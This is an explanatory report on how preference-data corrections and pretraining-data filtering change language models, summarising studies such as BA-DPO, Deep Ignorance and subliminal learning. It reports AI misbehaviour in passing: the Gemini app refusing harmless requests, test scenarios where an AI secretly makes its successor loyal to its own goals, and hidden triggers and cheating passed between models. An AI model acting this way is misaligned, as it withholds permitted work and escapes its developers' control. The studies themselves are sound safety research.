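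The language of the prompt can greatly change a model's answers. When asked in English whether Jordanians would choose freedom or security, Qwen2.5-72B gave freedom a probability of 100%. When asked in Arabic, it gave security a probability of 79.2%, closer to the 90% of Jordanians who choose it. Prompting in the local language helped other models less and made some less accurate. Developers therefore need to check synthetic answers against answers from real people in the group, and a developer who can reach enough of those people may not need the synthetic answers.

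### Keeping individual labels and modelling annotators' bias

Keeping each annotator's label, instead of a majority vote, preserves disagreement without changing any data. If the record links each judgement to an annotator's code, these labels can also help separate an annotator's habits from the quality of the answers.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, build this separation into training. They adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that skips the reward model. The developer first names an attribute that shouldn't matter, such as length. The probability that annotator k prefers X to Y is then

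σ(r(X) − r(Y) + θₖ(δ(X) − δ(Y))),

where δ is 1 for an answer that has the attribute and 0 otherwise, and θₖ is the annotator's bias towards it. Training estimates the biases together with the quality of the answers. When a long answer beats a short one, the bias explains part of the win and the model learns less from it. When a short answer wins against the bias, the model learns more.

In one test, Ferrara and colleagues signed the answers in an existing dataset with first names that suggest a gender and a race. They simulated 60 annotators who on average favoured some of those names. Before training, a small Qwen model chose a woman's name about half the time. Ordinary DPO raised that share to 96%, while BA-DPO kept it at about 55%. Across two models and both attributes, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO caused.

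The effect was smaller with real people. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, DPO lengthened the small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens on average, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. This is good evidence that a correction can change a model, but the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the annotators in the test with names were simulated.

Using one bias value for all annotators worked about as well as using a separate value for each, so a developer may be able to remove a common bias without knowing who made which judgement. Separate values did help to predict individual votes, however. For simulated annotators who disliked the names that most others favoured, the shared value predicted votes no better than chance.

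Ferrara and colleagues prove that annotators' judgements determine how much their biases differ, but not the average level of bias. More data of the same kind can't remove this limit on the method. If annotators choose the longer answer 70% of the time, the data fit equally well whether longer answers are better or all the annotators are biased towards length. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute about as common as it was before preference training, so it also keeps any bias the model already had. The developer can instead set a target, such as equal use of men's and women's names, which Ferrara and colleagues call a normative decision. The method also leaves in place any bias that nobody has named.

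### Whether ordinary preference training evens things out

Without a special correction, preference training may not make a model represent countries more equally. Jian and colleagues trained five models with two methods, DPO and GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), using a public preference dataset with human labels and a version that GPT had relabelled. Most of the trained models were no more accurate about people's values than before, and in most cases the differences between countries grew or stayed about the same. The human labels usually preserved accuracy better than GPT's, but they did not consistently do better on equality between countries.

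The study shows that a developer can't count on preference training to repair unequal representation as a side effect. It doesn't show that correcting preference data is useless. The annotators of its dataset, HH-RLHF, were all American, so there was little reason to expect more equal results across 59 countries. A fair test of correction would train the same model on weighted and unweighted judgements from many countries.

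### Overcorrection

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people. According to Gizmodo (2024), users were angry about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about the app's apparent refusal to show White people. Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

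Raghavan blames the tuning of the Gemini feature, which used an image model called Imagen 2, and doesn't mention the training data. But a data correction can go wrong in the same way. Showing a varied set of people is reasonable when a user asks for a football player, but not when they ask for a German soldier in 1943. If a developer balances every picture of a soldier by race, the model may lose the connection between a period and who its soldiers were.

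Overcorrection can also reverse a preference. Ferrara and colleagues compared BA-DPO with R-DPO, a method designed to stop models from favouring long answers. R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the extra length, compared with half for BA-DPO, but it made the model favour shorter answers more than the annotators did. At the strength R-DPO's developers recommend, answers dropped to only 138 tokens and the model used more formatting, such as headings and lists.

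Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this is a general risk. In their experiment, a length penalty shortened a small Llama model's answers from 204 to 170 tokens on average, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so that test alone would not have revealed the harm. The penalty changed the reward, not the data, but correcting data for one trait could push a model towards another in the same way.

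### Checking the result by group

Before correcting anything, the developer should set aside some data from every group and leave them uncorrected. Kamiran and Calders did this in all their experiments. The developer then trains two models with the same settings, one on the original data and one on the corrected data, and compares them on the held-out data. The table illustrates this for the three-country example, using invented figures for how often a reward model predicts an annotator's choice.

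| Held-out judgements | Original data | Weighted data |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 74% | 71% |
| Country B | 66% | 67% |
| Country C | 52% | 61% |
| All, by share of original judgements | 70% | 69% |
| All, by share of users | 65% | 67% |

The correction seems to have made the model slightly worse if the countries' scores are averaged in the original proportions, but it has made the model better if they are weighted by share of users, mostly because of gains in country C. Country A's score has fallen by three points, and the developer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

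A second comparison can reveal overcorrection. Ferrara and colleagues measured how accurately each model predicted annotators' choices between answers that differed in length, then subtracted its accuracy on answers that did not. A model that has learned a bias towards length is more accurate when the lengths differ. For the small Qwen model, the difference in accuracy was 0.13 after DPO, close to zero after BA-DPO and −0.04 after R-DPO. The negative value showed that R-DPO had overcorrected.

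Held-out judgements are not enough to test a correction, because they cover answers that other models wrote. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far. None of the 30 published studies of such corrections that they reviewed reported enough to show that the bias had gone. They recommend also measuring what the trained model writes, including traits the correction did not target, such as confidence and flattery. The developer should also include prompts where the correction should change nothing, such as a request for a picture of a particular historical figure.

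For country C, the held-out judgements should come from new annotators, most of them outside the capital. If the judgements came from the same 50 people, the weighted model could score well by learning those people's opinions, and the check would not reveal the fault in the original sample.

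## What excluding data does to a model

To find out how removing data changes a model, a developer has to run an ablation, which means training at least two models in the same way, one with the data and one without. For pretraining data, this requires pretraining twice, which is expensive even for a small model, so thorough ablations are rare. Six ablations from 2025 and 2026 cover very different material.

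*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological weapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical content as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of toxic or otherwise harmful text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) removed writing about AI, and *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) removed unsafe pictures from an image generator's training data.

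| Study | Parameters | Data left out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Documents with hazardous-biology keywords, 8.4% of the pretraining corpus | About chance on the stricter test of that knowledge |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medical words and passages | About chance on two medical exams |
| Li and colleagues | 1 billion | Posts from the forum 4chan, compared with shares of up to 25% | After preference training, a toxicity score of 39 without the posts and 27 with 10% |
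| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion | All but the pages rated safest | 43.8% of harmful requests succeeded, against 38.8% with all pages |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Most writing about AI, 9.3% of the pretraining corpus | The model chose the bad option 31% of the time, against 45% |
| Friedrich and colleagues | 1.2 billion | Unsafe images, 1.2% of the total | 16.6% of pictures were unsafe, against 20.6% |

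### Hazardous knowledge

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that the developer added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned certain information. They tested for knowledge about viruses and laboratory techniques that is fairly harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need.

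Their filter first looked for keywords, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Over 90% of the corpus passed this stage without further checks. A small classifier could then clear some of the remaining documents. The whole filter used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keyword search flagged.

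The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. Measuring the missing knowledge took more care, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-option test. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also built a stricter version in which the model rates each answer separately, and on that version the filtered models did no better than guessing.

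O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as many steps as models with safeguards added later. Further training on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous material.

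However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given. They did well on questions about a scientific paper when its abstract was in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection if a model can search the web. Circuit Breaking stopped models from using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked when models were both trained further and given a helpful abstract. Adding false biology to the training data didn't help, and often raised the filtered models' scores.

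Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents, because an article about farming may contain one useful sentence about infections. They used a sparse autoencoder to label medical tokens in a sample, then trained a small classifier on the labels. During pretraining, they stopped the model from learning to predict the medical tokens, and in some runs they also replaced those tokens with a blank marker. When the tokens were replaced, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model often answered health questions with fluent nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". It also became slightly worse at general biology, but not measurably worse at other sciences or the humanities.

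The factor of 7,000 doesn't measure how hard the knowledge is to restore. *DETER* (2026) also used medicine as a stand-in, in models of up to about a billion parameters. The largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical text after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a short novel. Training against medical text during pretraining raised this to 2.09 million tokens, which is still very little. Compared with a model that had unlearned medicine after training, Rathi and Radford's largest document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much text to recover, but their model with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as much.

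These results look much worse for filtering than the 300 million tokens of training it withstood in *Deep Ignorance*. Part of the difference probably comes from the measure, since a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, while exam questions require particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot for someone who already has the equipment. They think good data would be the attacker's main obstacle, since the harmless dataset and test they used cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering therefore seems to delay misuse and make it more expensive, but nobody has measured by how much for a real weapon.

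### Toxic text

Li and colleagues kept the amount of text from C4 constant and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. More posts made the base model more toxic, as expected, but the results were surprising when the researchers tried to make the models less toxic. The table shows scores on one test, where 100 is the most toxic.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
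|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while the model writes. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with other concepts, so suppressing it disturbs them too. They think that training on more examples produces a more distinct representation, which is easier to suppress. Simple classifiers that detect toxic text from a model's internal activity worked slightly better on the model trained on the most 4chan posts, which supports this explanation.

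With steering, toxicity began to rise again once the 4chan posts exceeded 10%. Strong steering reduced the score to 2.6 but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Jailbreaks succeeded in 38.5% of attempts on the steered model with the posts, compared with 46% without them, but with only 200 attempts this difference could be chance.

Maini and colleagues rated web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and pretrained models on different selections of them. After all the models received the same safety training, almost no harmful request succeeded against any of them. But after the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, harmful requests succeeded 38.8% of the time against the model pretrained on all the pages, and 43.8% against the one pretrained only on pages rated 0. They conclude that a model needs some exposure to harmful material to learn how to respond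 to it.

A gap of five percentage points between two models is weak evidence for that conclusion. There is stronger evidence that adding material helps. When the researchers added rewritten versions of mildly harmful pages, the success rate fell to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. It fell to about 8% when they also marked harmful passages with a warning tag during pretraining and steered the finished model away from text likely to need the tag. Using the tag only in fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%.

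The refusal dialogues resemble the test, so some of that gain may come from practice. Rewriting can also preserve history that a strict filter could have deleted. One of the pages was an archive entry about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, which a language model turned into a conversation between a parent and a child. The rewritten version keeps the subject, but its wording and emphasis are the model's.

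### Writing about misbehaving AI

The web has many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. To test whether such writing makes models behave that way, Tice and colleagues removed documents about AI and about menacing non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000, from some models' training data. For other models, they kept these documents and added synthetic accounts of AI behaving badly or well, which made up about 1% of the training tokens. They then tested each model on thousands of short scenarios with two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad option.

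| Training data | Scenarios covered by the added accounts | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Accounts of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of AI behaving well had a far larger effect than removing over 9% of the corpus. Tice and colleagues point out that these examples often show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, a situation the filtered model had hardly ever encountered. But the filter removed most writing about AI, favourable or not, so the experiment doesn't show what removing only the unfavourable writing would do.

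The advantage remained after fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the bad option 34% of the time, and the model trained with good examples did so 9% of the time. After this training, the model trained with accounts of bad behaviour also did better than the unfiltered one, much as Li and colleagues found with toxic text. The good examples lowered average scores on seven ability benchmarks by two to four percentage points.

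Adding good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, so a developer can try this without pretraining again. But the best timing may depend on the behaviour. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) studied harmful requests and found that it was better to start at the beginning of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

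Choosing between two written options is very different from acting on a choice, and these models were too weak for more realistic tests. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

### Unsafe images

Friedrich and colleagues trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures, such as violence, nudity and self-harm. They gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them intended to produce something unsafe. The share of unsafe results was 16.6% with no unsafe training images, 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, and 26.4% when 9.6% were. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, the share stayed around 1% for every version, so a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have seen no effect. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality.

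The remaining 16.6% might have come from unsafe pictures that the filter missed. To check, the researchers discarded every image that any of four classifiers considered unsafe, but the figure fell only to 13.6%. Training on filtered images from the real web instead of synthetic ones raised it to 23.1%. Replacing the text encoder, the component that interprets the prompt, with one designed for safety helped more, lowering the figure to 9.6%. The researchers suspect that the generator combines harmless elements into harmful scenes, much as a person who has seen knives and crowds can imagine a stabbing. The standard encoder had also been through its own training, which may have included unsafe material.

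The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a collection of 8 million and 26.2% in a collection of 1 million. With planted trigger phrases, the number of documents mattered rather than their share. A developer therefore can't assume either rule applies to a new kind of content.

Later training undid much of the gain. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned every version on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe. Unsafe output from the cleanest version rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, probably because the model became better at making realistic pictures of any kind. It remained safer than the others, but the gap between it and the version trained on the most unsafe images shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points.

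### Facts and dispositions

O'Brien and colleagues note that their success seems to contradict the two studies of toxic text, and they offer a speculative explanation. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never saw those documents can't supply it. A disposition, such as insulting people or going along with any request, doesn't depend on precise information, so a model can infer it from ordinary language or relearn it later. The model may also need examples of harm to recognise what it should avoid.

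In *No Safe Dose*, generated nudity and sexual content increased most consistently with the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear link. These results fit the idea that a generator needs naked bodies in its training data to draw them well, but can put together a humiliating scene from pictures of people in ordinary clothes.

Other results fit less well. Tice and colleagues' filter weakened a disposition, from 45% to 31%, without any added examples. Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject filtered out of its training data. They trained models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused other questions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions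 almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford think the first model simply learned to refuse when the words were unfamiliar. This would explain why filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. Refusing unfamiliar words wouldn't work for toxicity, because insults mostly contain common words. If Rathi and Radford are right, examples of harm are necessary only where harmful and harmless text look alike.

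Several findings would refute the explanation, or at least part of it:

- A large model works out the missing facts from harmless papers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats this as an open question, because models can sometimes infer things that no single training document states.
- A model pretrained without toxic text stays polite through as much hostile retraining as the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood.
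- A model that has never seen toxic text recognises it as reliably as one that has.

The six studies can't settle the question because they used different models, filters and tests. A fairer test would start with two copies of one corpus and remove a body of facts from the first and an equal amount of text displaying a disposition from the second. It would then train a model on each copy and measure how much retraining it takes to restore the facts or the disposition.

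### Traits that survive filtering in synthetic data

Filtering out a disposition is even harder when a model wrote the data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described an effect called subliminal learning, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", the same model without the instruction, on the rest. The student often came to prefer the teacher's favourite animal, although the data contained no mention of animals for a filter to find.

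The effect is fragile. Cloud and colleagues didn't find it when teacher and student came from different base models. Nief and colleagues got it when they trained a small set of added weights, a common way to save money known as LoRA, but not when they trained the whole model. Even with LoRA, the effect was weak when there were too few or too many added weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A student whose teacher favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in 12.9% when the prompt was empty, not far above the original 8.9%. The model Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect.

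Nief and colleagues conclude that it is an unreliable way for traits to spread. They could not check this for OpenAI's models, which had shown the effect in the original study, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. Other researchers have since found the effect in more realistic data:

- Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, had the teacher paraphrase ordinary text. The student's preference for the teacher's animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of that animal.
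- *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new tasks its researchers tried, and describes a method that can identify and prevent it without making the student worse at the task.
- *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a hidden trigger and a tendency to cheat in agent tasks can also pass to the student, but that success depends on the exact set-up.

Part of the signal may simply be which numbers the teacher produces more often. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with resampled sequences that kept only some of the original information. In very small models, these sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the effect.

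*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) studied synthetic records of AI agents whose instructions told them to misbehave. Even after the harmful actions were removed, models trained on the rest were still misaligned.

An auditor may still be able to detect a bias after a filter has removed every explicit mention of it. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes a method for guessing the topic of such a bias by comparing suspect answers with clean ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.83 when the researchers knew which model had written the data, but only 0.46 when they didn't, which is another reason to record the generating model. A developer can also choose a generator from a different model family, but the only direct check is to test the trained model for the generator's traits.

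### Running an ablation

Most developers can't afford to pretrain a model with billions of parameters twice, but they can run a small ablation before committing to a filter. The first step is to record in the decision log which behaviour the filter is meant to change and how large a change would justify using it.

The developer then needs at least three models: one trained on all the data, one on the filtered data, and one on data with the same number of documents removed at random. All three should train on the same number of tokens, which O'Brien and colleagues achieved by repeating some of the filtered data. The third model shows whether the filter's choice of documents matters. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested a filter that predicts which examples will cause misalignment. Across four models, it did as well as or better than no filtering, a simpler filter, and random removal of half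 the data. The results were mixed when compared with random removal of the same amount of data as the filter removed.

If the developer can afford it, they should train a fourth model with good examples added to its data, since adding them had a larger effect than removal in two of the six studies. Repeating the training with a different random seed also helps. Friedrich and colleagues repeated it for three of their mixtures and got results within 0.4 percentage points of the first run, which makes their 4-point effect credible.

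The table gives invented results for a filter that removes 8% of a corpus to make a model less hostile.

| Test | All data | Random 8% removed | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile replies to provocative prompts | 30% | 30% | 22% |
| General knowledge | 52% | 51% | 51% |
| Reading questions in the majority dialect | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| Reading questions in a minority dialect | 61% | 60% | 52% |
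| Hostile replies after fine-tuning on mathematics | 34% | 35% | 33% |

If each figure comes from 1,000 prompts, differences of less than about four percentage points may be chance. The fourth row shows that the filter has made the model worse for speakers of the minority dialect, probably by deleting much of their writing, as C4's blocklist may have done. A developer who looked only at the first two rows would miss this and adopt the filter, and the general-knowledge test doesn't reveal it either. The last row shows that ordinary fine-tuning has removed the filter's benefit. Reweighting or good examples would be a better choice here.

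The developer should test for the target behaviour in several ways. The tests must include provocative prompts, because unsafe training images had no visible effect when prompts were ordinary. For hazardous knowledge, the developer should also put the missing information in the prompt and see whether the model can use it. The fine-tuning test should include harmless data, which is what most customers will use. If the developer plans to release the weights, the fine-tuning test should also include data chosen to restore the behaviour, with results measured at several points to show how much retraining it takes to undo the filter's effect.

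### How far small models are a guide

Small ablations predict fairly well which corpus will produce the more capable model. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 corpora and found that the ranking from models with 150 million parameters was right for about 80% of pairs at 1 billion parameters, compared with 50% by chance. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that such rankings depend on the small model's learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. Developers should therefore check that a ranking holds at more than one learning rate. Both studies measured ability or general text prediction, so their figures may not apply to safety.

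Large models may also respond differently to filters than small ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large enough models tolerate junk data and even learn from it, so a quality filter that helps a small model may be useless or harmful for a large one. The same ability could weaken a filter for hazardous knowledge, because a large model might learn a lot from the few documents the filter missed. But Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. However, their larger models also needed less retraining to recover, relative to the computing power spent on pretraining. Tripling the size of an image generator made almost no difference.

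All of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion at a time. It was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 43 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. A filter that works at 6.9 billion parameters is worth trying on a larger model, but it may not work there.

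Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford write that most leading developers apply basic filters to pretraining data as part of their safety work, and they cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what several companies had published by 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the effect. Test results for a finished model can't show the effect of filtering alone, because they combine the effects of pretraining and everything that came after it. This is true of the figures for Beam, which Reflection states refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. To isolate the filter's effect, a company would have to publish results for a comparison model trained without it. That model could be much smaller than the one the company sells.
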